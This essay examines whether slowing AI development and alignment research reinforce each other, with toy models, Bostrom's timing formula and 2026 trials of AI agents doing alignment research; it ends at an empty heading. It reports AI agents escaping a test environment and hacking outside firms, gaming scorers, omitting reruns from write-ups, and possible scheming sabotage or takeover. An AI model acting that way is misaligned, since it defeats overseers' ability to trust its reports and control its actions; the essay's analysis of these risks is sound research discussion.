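# Do slowing AI development and making progress on alignment reinforce each other?

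## What does it mean to call capability restraint and alignment progress complements?

People who fear losing control of advanced AI usually propose two remedies. Alignment progress means improving the knowledge and methods for building AI systems that do what their developers intend and do not seek power against them. Capability restraint means deliberately slowing, limiting or steering the development of more capable AI for the sake of safety, from a short wait before the next training run to an international halt. Restraint was for a long time the less respectable of the two. In 2022, AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* described a community of people worried about AI who usually responded to the idea with "of course not".

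That has changed, and some of those who now take restraint seriously think both remedies help and that each makes the other more valuable. In their view, a year of delay improves safety more when alignment research is moving quickly, and good research is more useful when it has time to finish.

Capability restraint and alignment progress are both responses to the fear that AI will become more capable faster than people learn to make it safe. This could happen partly because AI systems now do much of the work of building AI systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that the length of task models could reliably complete on their own was doubling roughly every four months, compared with every seven months in the earlier trend. It also reports that Anthropic's model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. On a recurring test of how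 much a model can speed up the code for training a small AI system, Claude went from about a threefold speedup in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. If the trend continues far enough, it ends in recursive self-improvement, where AI systems build more capable AI systems, which then do the same.

Meanwhile, there have already been small failures of control. OpenAI revealed on July 21, 2026 that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic wants the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development so that alignment research can "keep up". Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind,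 OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) that staff at those companies had asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown or pause.

### Three security factors

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic who writes on this subject in his own name, describes how the remedies fit together in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). He names three "security factors". Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely. Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given step in development is. Capability restraint is the ability to hold back or redirect development when safety requires it. Most safety progress is alignment progress, but Carlsmith also counts measures such as better cybersecurity, which don't change an AI system's motives but make the world harder for it to attack.

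In an earlier essay, from March 2025, Carlsmith connects the factors through a toy model that puts the power of AI systems on a single scale. A developer's "capability frontier" is the most powerful system it has built or deployed, and its "safety range" extends up to the most powerful system it could build or deploy safely. The developer is safe while the frontier stays inside the range. Safety progress extends the range, and restraint keeps the frontier inside it. Developers use risk evaluation, which includes forecasts and tests for dangerous capabilities, to determine where the frontier and the edge of the range are. To reach superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) without disaster, developers must extend the range until it includes superintelligence, and must refrain from unsafe steps until then.

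Carlsmith's analogy is an expedition into a dark cave where some areas are covered in slime that releases poison gas when touched. A heat lamp melts the slime harmlessly and a weak flashlight helps to find it, but the explorers also need the discipline to wait until the slime has melted before walking on. They need both the lamp and the discipline, because a better lamp is little use if they keep walking, and stopping without a lamp won't get them through the cave.

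At any single moment, though, restraint and safety progress are not complements in the toy model. The margin that matters is between the frontier and the edge of the range, and a developer can widen it by one notch either by learning to handle a more powerful system or by not building one. They become complements only over time. While a developer holds its frontier in place, its researchers keep extending the range, and the distance they gain is their speed multiplied by the length of the wait. If their speed doubles, each month of waiting yields twice as much. Carlsmith likewise argues that the amount of time available still matters in automated alignment research, where AI systems do much or most of the work.

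In a comment on a later essay by Carlsmith, a reader named John objected to this model. He argued that the frontier and the safety range are far from independent, so treating them separately needs a justification. He also found the safety range ambiguous, because the most capable system a company could deploy safely if it did everything right may be well beyond the most capable one it would deploy safely given its actual internal coordination. Carlsmith conceded that the two quantities are not independent but kept the distinction as a natural simplification. John's point matters somewhat for whether restraint and safety progress are complements, because a technique that makes models follow instructions more reliably may extend the safety range but also make the next, more powerful model easier to sell, which adds to the pressure against restraint.

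### One actor or many, one pause or a standing rule

The amount of time gained through restraint depends on who exercises it. Carlsmith distinguishes what one developer can do alone from what requires several. A developer with a lead can "burn" it by spending the months it is ahead on safety work while competitors catch up. A developer with no lead, or one too short to matter, can still drop out of the race and accept falling behind, perhaps while continuing to publish safety research that others can use. The great advantage of both options is that they don't require anyone else's agreement.

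The weakness of these options is that other developers keep going. A developer that burns its lead gains only as much time as the lead provides, which may be very little if everyone has been racing to get one. If a developer drops out, those still racing pose the risk it wanted to avoid. Anthropic similarly says that a single company could pause immediately, but that this would mostly change who the front-runner is.

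Collective restraint means that several actors slow down together under an agreement among companies, domestic regulation, or an international treaty, backed by inspection and enforcement. Carlsmith is comparatively hopeful about domestic regulation. He imagines companies that still compete and keep their trade secrets, but must submit a safety case to a government body before each potentially dangerous step. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to train or use in a particular way. Aviation and nuclear power are already regulated somewhat like this. Rival countries have no such neutral body between them, and he thinks even a serious international effort is more likely to hold for a few years than for decades.

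Carlsmith prefers restraint that applies anew at each level of capability, as in the "responsible scaling policies" under which some companies have tied further development to safety standards. The word "pause" suggests a single interruption in which researchers make a great deal of progress before the race resumes, and he thinks this picture is misleading. Restraint at each level doesn't rely on one stretch of research to solve the problem for good. It does require standards for the next stage that developers can actually meet, and someone to judge whether they have met them. The idea has support outside his essays. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal for a scheme among frontier developers, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that labs should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The proposal contrasts such pauses with earlier calls for a temporary moratorium,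 which were not tied to tests for dangerous capabilities.

Restraint can also be selective. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* argues for limiting the most dangerous capabilities, above all the ability to do AI research and development, while encouraging the most helpful ones. *The AGI awakeness valley of doom* counts as slowing any path on which superintelligence arrives later than it otherwise would have, even if a government only declines to speed up development. That baseline is sensible because the time restraint gains is the difference between when a dangerous system arrives and when it would have arrived without restraint. A pause that competitors use to catch up may therefore gain less time than it lasts.

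### Useful together is not the same as complementary

Two inputs are complements when more of one raises the value of an extra unit of the other, and substitutes when more of one lowers it. Two inputs can therefore be substitutes even if both are useful or, in practice, indispensable.

Suppose a permanent ban on dangerous AI would hold with probability *a*, alignment would succeed with probability *b*, the two outcomes are independent, and either success would be enough to avert disaster. The chance of averting disaster is then 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). Strengthening the ban to raise *a* from 0.3 to 0.4 adds ten percentage points to that chance if alignment is certain to fail, but only five if alignment has a 50% chance of success, since half the time the ban would not have been needed. Both measures help, but they are substitutes because each adds less when the other is more likely to succeed.

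Restraint and alignment progress are complements if averting disaster requires both that developers hold back long enough and that researchers learn how to make the system safe. The chance of averting disaster is then *a* × *b*, so the same improvement in restraint now adds nothing if alignment is hopeless and five percentage points if alignment has an even chance of success.

Whether restraint and alignment progress are complements depends largely on what restraint is for. Someone who hopes never to build superintelligence is imagining something like the either-or case, in which a ban that holds makes alignment research largely unnecessary. Carlsmith thinks that renouncing superintelligence forever would be a serious mistake and, more importantly here, that restraint in practice would have too many gaps to prevent it forever. If restraint eventually fails or ends, someone has to use the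 time before then to make progress on alignment, so the case in which both must succeed is the better description.

### A worked illustration

The either-or and both-must-succeed cases are extremes. A simple formula, invented for the purpose and fitted to no data, shows how the same two inputs can be complements in one range and substitutes in another. Let the chance that researchers solve alignment in time be

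P = 1 − exp(−rT/D)

where r is the speed of alignment research, T is the time available before the dangerous system arrives, and D is the difficulty of the problem. The formula describes a search with a constant chance of success per month for as long as it goes on. The average search takes D/r, so a problem twice as hard takes twice as long at the same speed.

The value of a little more time is the derivative of P with respect to T, which is (r/D)·exp(−rT/D). To find out whether faster research raises or lowers that value, differentiate again, this time with respect to r:

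∂²P/∂r∂T = (1/D)·exp(−rT/D)·(1 − rT/D)

The first two factors are always positive, so the sign depends on the last one. Time and research speed are complements while rT is less than D, and substitutes once rT exceeds D. When rT equals D, P is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

With D set at 4, doubling the available time from one year to two has these effects:

| Research speed r | Chance of success, T = 1 | Chance of success, T = 2 | Gain from the second year |
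|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 39% | 17 points |
| 2 | 39% | 63% | 24 points |
| 8 | 86% | 98% | 12 points |

When research is faster, more gets done in the second year, but the first year is also more likely to have been enough. When r rises from 1 to 2, the extra output has the larger effect, so the second year adds more to the chance of success. By r = 8, the chance of success after one year is 86%, so a second year can add at most 14 percentage points.

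At r = 0.1, the second year adds about two points. This is roughly how people would see delay if they think present-day alignment research achieves next to nothing. Carlsmith attributes a view of this kind to the leadership of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about AI, as of early 2024. On this view, they would first use the time gained from a long pause, T, to raise r by enhancing human intelligence, and leave alignment to the smarter people who result.

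*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi), quotes a commenter named Nick whose view rests on a less drastic change in r. Nick used to think slowing down was pointless, and he still thought that a year's pause at the time of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, would have changed nothing. He changed his mind about slowing down now after seeing how much AI agents had sped up the best alignment researchers he knew, and he thought six more months "might decide how this goes". This is an impression rather than a measurement, but it is a claim of complementarity, and it implies that we are on the rising part of the curve.

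Two of the formula's assumptions are questionable. First, it treats r and T as separate quantities, but restraint may well affect both. Carlsmith notes in a footnote that holding back more capable AI also limits the AI labor (work done by AI systems) available for safety research, so a longer T may come with a lower r than researchers would otherwise have had. Second, the formula treats alignment as one problem with one deadline. If developers must instead clear three equally hard levels in a row, with time T at each, the chance of clearing all of them is P cubed, and the two inputs remain complements until rT reaches about 1.74 times D. At that point, the chance of clearing each level is about 82%, but the chance of clearing all three is only 56%. The inputs therefore remain complements over a wider range under a standing rule that applies at every level than under a single pause.

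Three arguments support the view that the world is in the range where restraint and alignment progress are complements. Delay gives automated alignment research time to run, research results show where restraint is needed and make it believable, and pursuing both hedges against not knowing how hard alignment is. Two counterarguments concern scarcity. Restraint and alignment research may draw on the same AI labor and computing power, and they may compete for the same people and political capital.

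## What does extra time buy when AI systems do the alignment research?

AI labor speeds up both alignment research and capabilities research. If both ran exactly ten times faster, whichever would have finished first would still finish first, in a tenth of the time. The case for delay therefore also requires that developers can hold back capabilities research while AI systems continue alignment research, and that some alignment work takes a long time no matter how many AI systems work on it.

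### Two feedback loops

Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. The capabilities loop is recursive self-improvement. In the safety loop, people use the systems they can already use safely to work on the three security factors, for example by doing alignment research or developing ways to check that a rival is keeping to an agreement. If that work succeeds, people can safely use more capable systems, which do the next round of safety work better. In the toy model, the capabilities loop pushes the frontier outward and the safety loop extends the safety range.

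The capabilities loop is well under way. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* of November 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) now run experiments for AI companies as well as writing code, and in some projects they propose and test ideas, though people still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. The safety loop so far exists mostly at a small scale. *ReSI* (2026), for example, describes a system that repeatedly updates a model's safety measures and checks every update against a fixed standard.

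Restraint is meant to slow the capabilities loop while the safety loop keeps running. For instance, a developer could stop using its best model to build a successor and have thousands of copies of that model do alignment research instead. But the safety loop would also go without more capable systems, so the developer would have a very large research staff whose ability stays the same. How much that staff can achieve depends on how capable the model is when the developer stops.

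### The sweet spot

Carlsmith suggests that the best place to stop may be a "sweet spot" where AI systems are capable enough to improve safety work radically but, given the precautions people have taken, cannot overpower humanity. The strategy he describes is to reach this zone, stay in it for as long as possible, get the systems to do an enormous amount of useful safety work, and hope that things are a lot better afterwards.

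A delay before AI systems reach the sweet spot mostly gives humans more time to do research. Systems beyond the sweet spot could take over if they chose to, so people depend on their not wanting to. Carlsmith expects that anyone who builds superintelligence will eventually have to go beyond it. Work done during the sweet spot therefore has to make enough progress on AI systems' motives for that move to be safe. People can also extend the sweet spot to more capable systems by improving cybersecurity and monitoring, which leaves those systems fewer ways to seize power. AI labor can help with both.

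The sweet spot may not exist, because systems good enough to transform alignment research might already be good enough to take over. It might also be so narrow that developers pass through it before anyone can make much use of it, or people might fail to get the systems to do their best work. Carlsmith also worries that AI systems will learn to automate capabilities research well before they are any good at alignment research, so they would greatly speed up capabilities progress before doing much for safety. Restraint would help if the sweet spot is narrow, since slower progress means more months inside it, but not if there is no sweet spot.

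### Why plentiful labor does not mean plentiful time

In a toy example from an older debate among alignment researchers, aligning an advanced AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 come in five-year pieces that different people can do in parallel, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four tasks that can run at the same time but take at least 25 years each, because every step within a task depends on the one before. If dangerous AI is 26 years away, the researchers succeed with a year to spare. Bringing it forward by two years would make them fail, even if doing so also completed all 900 person-years of the parallel work.

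Now suppose that AI systems finish the parallel part, which is nine-tenths of the work, on the first day and do each of the four serial tasks ten times faster. The project still takes two and a half years. Adding more AI systems doesn't shorten it, because the serial tasks already have all the workers they can use. If dangerous AI were two years away, the researchers would need a delay of at least six months.

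Even a tenfold speedup may be an overestimate, because AI systems may not accelerate every step. If a share *s* of each task continues at human speed and AI systems do the rest *k* times faster, then by Amdahl's law the task takes 25 × (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*) years.

| Share of each serial task that stays at human speed | AI does the rest 10 times faster | AI does the rest 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|
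| None | 2.5 years | 0.25 years |
| 10% | 4.75 years | 2.7 years |
| 20% | 7 years | 5.2 years |

With a fifth of the work at human speed, the task takes at least five years even if AI systems do everything else instantly.

Capabilities research may have bottlenecks too, which can change whether alignment finishes in time. Suppose AI systems speed up all capabilities research tenfold, so that dangerous AI arrives in 2.6 years instead of the original 26. If they also speed up every alignment task tenfold, alignment finishes about five weeks before dangerous AI arrives. If a tenth of the alignment work stays at human speed, alignment finishes more than two years too late. But if a tenth of the capabilities work stays at human speed as well, dangerous AI takes about 4.9 years, and alignment again finishes slightly before it. So slow steps in alignment research make it finish too late only if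 they are a larger share of the work than the slow steps in capabilities research.

Long experiments probably don't create that difference by themselves, since a large model takes a long time to train whatever the purpose, but checking the results might. Capabilities researchers can often just see whether a score went up, which Carlsmith calls "number-go-up" work. He thinks much of alignment research is closer to ordinary experimental science, which people are fairly good at judging, although it is harder than reading a score. But some alignment questions are conceptual, and no experiment or proof will settle them. Researchers have to think and argue about them, as philosophers do, and humanity's record of reaching agreement that way is much weaker.

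*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives a further reason why alignment is harder to check. Nobody can safely put a powerful AI system in a position to do serious harm and wait to see whether it does. Researchers therefore measure stand-ins, such as how the system behaves in honesty tests or what happens in weaker models, and must then judge how much they can infer from the results about how the system would behave when it could do serious harm. Capabilities researchers usually don't have this problem because they can measure what they want to improve.

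The share of the work that is slow could shrink. Carlsmith hopes to automate the experimental research first, then use it to develop better ways of checking the conceptual research. He also points out that people needn't approve each step before the next begins, since they could review the work as it comes in and intervene only when they find a problem. Some of the 25 years in the toy example may also reflect how humans do science. Its author suspected that a field sometimes needs a new generation of researchers to escape the bad concepts of the old one, and retraining an AI system may be much quicker than raising a generation of scientists.

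The difference between labor and time also affects what people should mean by a "one-year pause". A useful measure is a year's worth of resources devoted to safety, meaning that a developer spends as much labor and computing power on safety as it would normally spend on everything in a year. By this measure, a company that stops training new models for twelve months but moves the staff to product development has hardly paused at all, while one that devotes half its resources to safety for two years has paused for one. For serial work, though, the slower schedule is better. If the four tasks need two and a half years and only a small part of the company's resources, two years at half strength leave six months of work to do, while one year at full strength leaves eighteen. (How developers ought to divide their computing power is a separate problem.)

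### Whether 2023 was too early

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a delay was worth little until recently. He writes that the problem with the calls for a pause in 2023 was always "what would you do with the extra time", because models of that period couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of much deception or hacking. He compares studying alignment on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he thinks researchers can now learn a great deal from models about what goes wrong and how to prevent it. He believes slowing down could greatly reduce the risk if it gained an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability and developers used that time for alignment.

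Amodei's point is mainly about AI systems as objects of study, whereas Carlsmith's sweet spot is about AI systems as workers. These uses may become available at different times, since a model that deceives its users is worth studying even if it is useless as a researcher. The toy example shows how much AI workers could add. One year of human work completes 4% of a 25-year task, and one year of work at ten times the speed completes 40%. If AI systems provide that speedup, a year of research now would accomplish as much as ten years at the 2023 pace.

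There are good reasons to be uneasy about this argument. The serial tasks in the toy example are mostly theoretical, and people could have worked on them in 2023 without a powerful model to study. Slowing down later is also more dangerous because, as Carlsmith acknowledges, AI systems in the sweet spot are closer to being able to overpower people, and they are probably capable enough to drive very fast progress if someone decides to use them for that. Amodei himself worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that escaped from OpenAI in July, but more capable, could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers. If he is even roughly right, there isn't much time to wait for AI systems that are better at research before slowing down.

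In the debate that produced the toy example, an imaginary capabilities researcher promises to stop at the brink, when there will be a real misaligned mind to study and far more people and money to study it. The reply was that little time would be left by then. Several groups would make the same discoveries at about the same time, poor security would let secrets leak, and people excited about the technology would talk themselves into continuing. Carlsmith is similarly skeptical of plans to race to the brink and stop at the last second. He also questions whether people have a fixed amount of restraint that they should save for when it is most valuable. Early attempts might make later ones easier, because governments and companies would have practiced coordinating and built some of the systems they need to do it.

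Amodei's objection to pausing in 2023 is stronger against a single early pause than against preparing to slow down later. The argument is also convenient for him, since his company kept building AI throughout those years. But his disagreement with the people who wanted to stop earlier matters much less than it did, because they still want to slow down and he now agrees that the extra time would be useful. This leaves aside the harm of delay to people who would have benefited from AI sooner. How useful the time would be depends on whether AI agents can do alignment research.

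### What AI agents have managed so far

AI agents already do very well on alignment problems that come with a score. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a trial run partly through Anthropic's fellowship program, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude agents the open problem of how to train a strong model using only a weaker one as supervisor. People will face a similar problem when they supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. The score is the share of the performance gap closed between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, with 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000.

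The gap between those two numbers exaggerates the achievement somewhat. The agents could submit as many attempts as they liked and see the score each time, so they were partly fitting their methods to the test. The best method carried over to math and coding problems that the agents hadn't worked on, but another method failed on coding. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspected they had set up that test badly.

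Results held up better in a larger trial, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, in which Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents try to fix ten known problems, including deception, flattery of users and obedience to malicious instructions hidden in a document. For each problem, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each on a small model for about half an hour on a single chip, and read one another's results. They never saw the test questions, and the researchers kept one further benchmark entirely secret from them. The leading method improved the original model's results on that secret benchmark for all ten problems, and the gains generally persisted on models up to 4.7 times as large.

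Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. Their ideas covered seven of the ten problems, and the best agent-made method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher. The comparison favored the agents, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore see the results as support for a division of labor in which people choose the tests, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find.

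In another experiment, agents trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 with only about 2,400 examples until its alignment scores approached those of the released model. This resembles an AI company's work more than the experiments on small models do, but the scores covered only the ten problems the agents were trying to fix.

The trials give mixed evidence on how much human guidance agents need. Wen and colleagues found that their agents progressed faster when each started with a different broad direction, because otherwise they all pursued the same few approaches. Chen and colleagues found no benefit from starting agents on a specific human idea. These findings are compatible, since Wen and colleagues also got worse results from giving agents detailed ideas than from giving them vague directions, although another AI model had written the detailed ideas. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026)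 finds that people still play a pivotal role in the vaguer job of inventing new benchmarks, particularly in coming up with ideas.

Capabilities research also has many problems where results can be scored. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had 18 models try to speed up the training of a small language model in 153 runs, some as long as eight days. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such experiments, reports that agents beat the company's human baseline. Progress on scored tasks therefore helps both capabilities and safety research, and without restraint on AI development there is no particular reason to expect safety research to gain more.

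Agents do much worse when they have to work out for themselves what would count as an answer. Kirgis and colleagues took the research questions from two papers that were not yet public, one about controlling the personas that language models adopt and the other about a type of model for tabular data. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, and computing power for experiments. The original authors reviewed the results as they would conference submissions, and gave one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

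The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and their initial hypotheses resembled those of the human authors. But they rejected promising ideas after small, weak tests and then stuck with whatever was left. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers repeatedly criticized the drafts, and the agents usually responded by adding caveats. A run with a different model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same way. Neither paper came close to succeeding, although two papers are a tiny sample and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them.

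Both agents also finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent, even though the researchers had encouraged them to use it and given them an extra 24 hours. Extra time helps little if agents don't know how to use it. With agents like these, a longer pause would help mostly on problems where people can define a score to measure progress, and people would have to do much of the remaining work themselves.

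*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, reports a test that falls somewhere between the two kinds of task. The goal was measurable, but the agents had to invent a new training method to reach it. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of chip time to match the gains from a recent human method that they had never seen. Sol's method achieved 35% of those gains on a generous reading, and 15% after Owen and Bye adjusted for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

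Newer models did better, but they had probably seen the human paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method from memory. Fable 5.1 tried the same but gave up after several failed experiments. Neither fully matched the original result, so having the idea was evidently not the only difficulty.

The trials suggest that the best systems have entered the sweet spot for some alignment research but not all. A year of delay could already allow a huge amount of work on scored problems, but on conceptual problems it would still mainly add a year of human thought, with better research assistants.

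### When people can't rely on what the agents report

Several of these trials also produced misleading results. In Epoch AI's test, both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance gave them a better score, though their notes indicated that this would inflate the result. Sol left the reruns out of its write-up, and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing. In the trial by Wen and colleagues, the agents extracted correct answers from the scoring system by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. The researchers hadn't predicted this or the agents' other tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found new ones.

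Cheating was rarer in the trial by Chen and colleagues, who detected it in 2.4% of 1,601 runs and excluded those runs. They had an AI monitor inspect the code for every method before the agents could run it. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating of this sort, and noted that their agents readily abandoned attractive claims that failed a test. But the agents still drew conclusions in their papers that the evidence didn't support.

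If people have to check everything, research can go only as fast as they can check it. People can automate some of the checking, as Chen and colleagues did, but *Aligning Autoresearch* finds that agents are not yet good enough at locating where another agent cheated. In the trial by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers noticed many of the flaws that the human experts noticed, but listed the fatal ones alongside many minor ones. The reviewers also never accepted a draft in the agents' self-reviews, so it is unclear whether they could have recognized a good paper.

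Bowkis and colleagues think this problem will get worse as people hand over more of the research to AI agents, even if the agents have no hidden aims. Developers train agents to produce work that people approve of, so the mistakes that survive training will tend to be ones people don't notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no human would think to look for. For example, an agent might put the word "scheming" in the file name of a test for scheming, and so reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

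The agents may also make correlated mistakes, because they share the same training and often the same underlying model. If ten studies each have a one-in-five chance of wrongly indicating that a system is safe, and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if there is a 5% chance that all ten share a false assumption that makes them wrong, the chance that they are all wrong is at least 5%, and an eleventh study with the same assumption would not reduce it. Spending more time producing the same kind of evidence would then make people more confident without making them safer. This could be worse than finding no solution, because developers who know they have failed can at least keep waiting.

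Extra time can help here if people spend it on different methods and independent checks. Scheming agents, which secretly pursue aims of their own, are a harder problem. They could sabotage alignment research in ways designed to survive inspection, or withhold their best ideas, while working as hard as ever on capabilities. In 2025, Carlsmith thought the models of the time were unlikely to be doing this. If later models did, he would consider using them temporarily for results that people can check very strictly, above all for research on how to rule out scheming. But he thinks the first response should be to look for another plan, such as capability restraint. In the toy example, people would then complete closer to 4% than 40% of each serial task during a year of delay, and the delay would have to last decades unless they found a way to trust the agents or to enhance human researchers.

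## How long a delay is worth its cost?

A delay of decades could result in an enormous number of deaths, because about 170,000 people die every day and safe superintelligence might save many of them. Dangers such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war would also continue during the delay. How long a delay should last therefore depends on how quickly alignment research lowers the risk from AI.

### Bostrom's model

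In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. A patient who postpones the operation may get a more skillful surgeon but may also die first. Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive today and leaves future generations for later work.

He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and about 1,400 years with it, because medicine would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching now then raises life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone is above 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. The threshold is this high because the only alternative is never launching. A 90% risk falls below it, but would be a terrible one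 to take today if people could get it down to 10% in five years.

To compare launch dates, Bostrom assumes that safety work reduces the risk by a constant proportion each year. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40, or 2.5%), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), p₀ the chance that a launch today would kill everyone, and r the rate at which that chance declines. If the launch comes after t years, the number of years people can expect to live is

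E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) · (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

The first term is the time they expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until then, multiplied by the chance that the launch goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow. E(t) is highest at

t* = (1/r) · ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

or at zero if that comes out negative. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes these results:

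| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | no delay | no delay | no delay | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | no delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

The falls are proportional, so a 10% fall takes a risk of 20% to 18% in the first year.

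The best delay depends less on the starting risk than one might expect. If the risk falls by half each year, raising the starting risk from 20% to 99% adds only a little over two years, because doubling p₀ lengthens t* by the time research needs to halve the risk. The risk at which people should stop waiting doesn't depend on p₀. It is (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), which is about 3% if the risk falls by half each year, 19% if it falls by 10%, and 69% if it falls by 1%. When research is that slow, people in the model do best to accept a launch that will probably kill them, because even more of them would die while waiting for better odds.

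The rate at which the risk falls also determines how much people's preferences affect the best delay. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best delay is eight months. It grows to 2.6 years if people discount future years by 3% annually. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, the best delay drops to zero. If people also value extra years less the more they already have, it goes back up to 1.1 years. If the risk instead falls by half each year, the same changes only move the best delay between 1.9 and 2.6 years.

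Bostrom doubts that progress on alignment will be steady. He expects a burst once developers have a system capable enough to become superintelligence, because they can then study that system and use it as a researcher. In his example, the fastest progress lasts weeks to months and fairly fast progress continues for about another year, by which time the easy problems have been solved. The best pause often lasts months or a few years and comes after the system exists but before its full deployment. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", since in some scenarios people should even hurry to reach that stage.

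The advice to hurry depends heavily on the burst, and following it leaves less time for any serial alignment work that people can do without such a system.

### The price of a year

Bostrom's death rate may be much too high. Carlsmith points out that about 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, which is 0.75% rather than 2.5%. Bostrom gets the higher figure by treating a child as just as likely to die this year as an 80-year-old, when most deaths actually come late in life. For a delay of a few years, Carlsmith's figure is the better one. It makes a large difference: with a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's formula gives a best delay of eight months at his death rate and about 11 years at Carlsmith's. (Eleven years is somewhat too long, since the people now alive would be older by the end and would die at a higher rate.)

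Carlsmith also extends the argument from individual deaths to the survival of civilization. He assumes a 0.1% chance each year of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI, or roughly 10% over a century. If safe superintelligence would eliminate both kinds of danger, another year of delay is worth it if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by at least 0.1 percentage points for someone who cares only about the survival of civilization, or 1 percentage point for someone who cares mostly about people alive today.

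Carlsmith thinks research could easily clear this bar for years, though maybe not for decades. He therefore expects that a wise and well-coordinated world would hold back superintelligence for several years. But he criticizes supporters of restraint who would keep waiting even when the risk is 1% or less, or until someone has a formal proof of safety, without asking how fast the risk is still falling. Past some point, waiting would expose people to more danger than it removes.

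### Faster research, longer and then shorter delays

A simpler calculation, with invented numbers, shows how the best delay changes with the speed of research. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and halves every h years, and each year of waiting costs 0.75 percentage points. The total loss from waiting t years is then

L(t) = 20 × 2^(−t/h) + 0.75t

This is smallest at t = h × log₂(18.5/h), or at zero if h is more than about 18.5.

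| Risk halves every | Best delay | Risk left at launch | Points saved compared with no delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 0 | 20% | 0 |
| 10 years | about 9 years | 10.8% | 2.5 |
| 5 years | about 9 years | 5.4% | 7.5 |
| 2 years | 6.4 years | 2.2% | 13.0 |
| 1 year | 4.2 years | 1.1% | 15.8 |

If the risk halves every 20 years, the first year of delay lowers it by less than 0.7 points, so it isn't worth waiting at all. If research goes twice as fast, so that the risk halves every 10 years, it is worth waiting almost nine years. The best delay is longest, at just under ten years, when the risk halves about every seven years. With even faster research, the best delay is shorter because less risk remains to be removed. The tenth year of a delay lowers the risk by about 0.5 points if the risk halves every 20 years, 0.7 points if it halves every five, and only 0.02 points if it halves every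 year.

As in the earlier formula, alignment progress and a long delay are complements at first, but become substitutes once research is fast enough. The last column shows that being able to delay at all keeps getting more valuable as research speeds up. Very fast alignment research would therefore be a good reason not to slow down for a decade, but not a good reason to give up a delay of four years.

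Nobody knows how quickly alignment research lowers the risk. The trials with AI agents measured progress on particular problems, and a model that flatters its users less may be only slightly less likely to cause a catastrophe. Two people who agree on today's risk could therefore reasonably want delays of very different lengths.

### How long rivals allow

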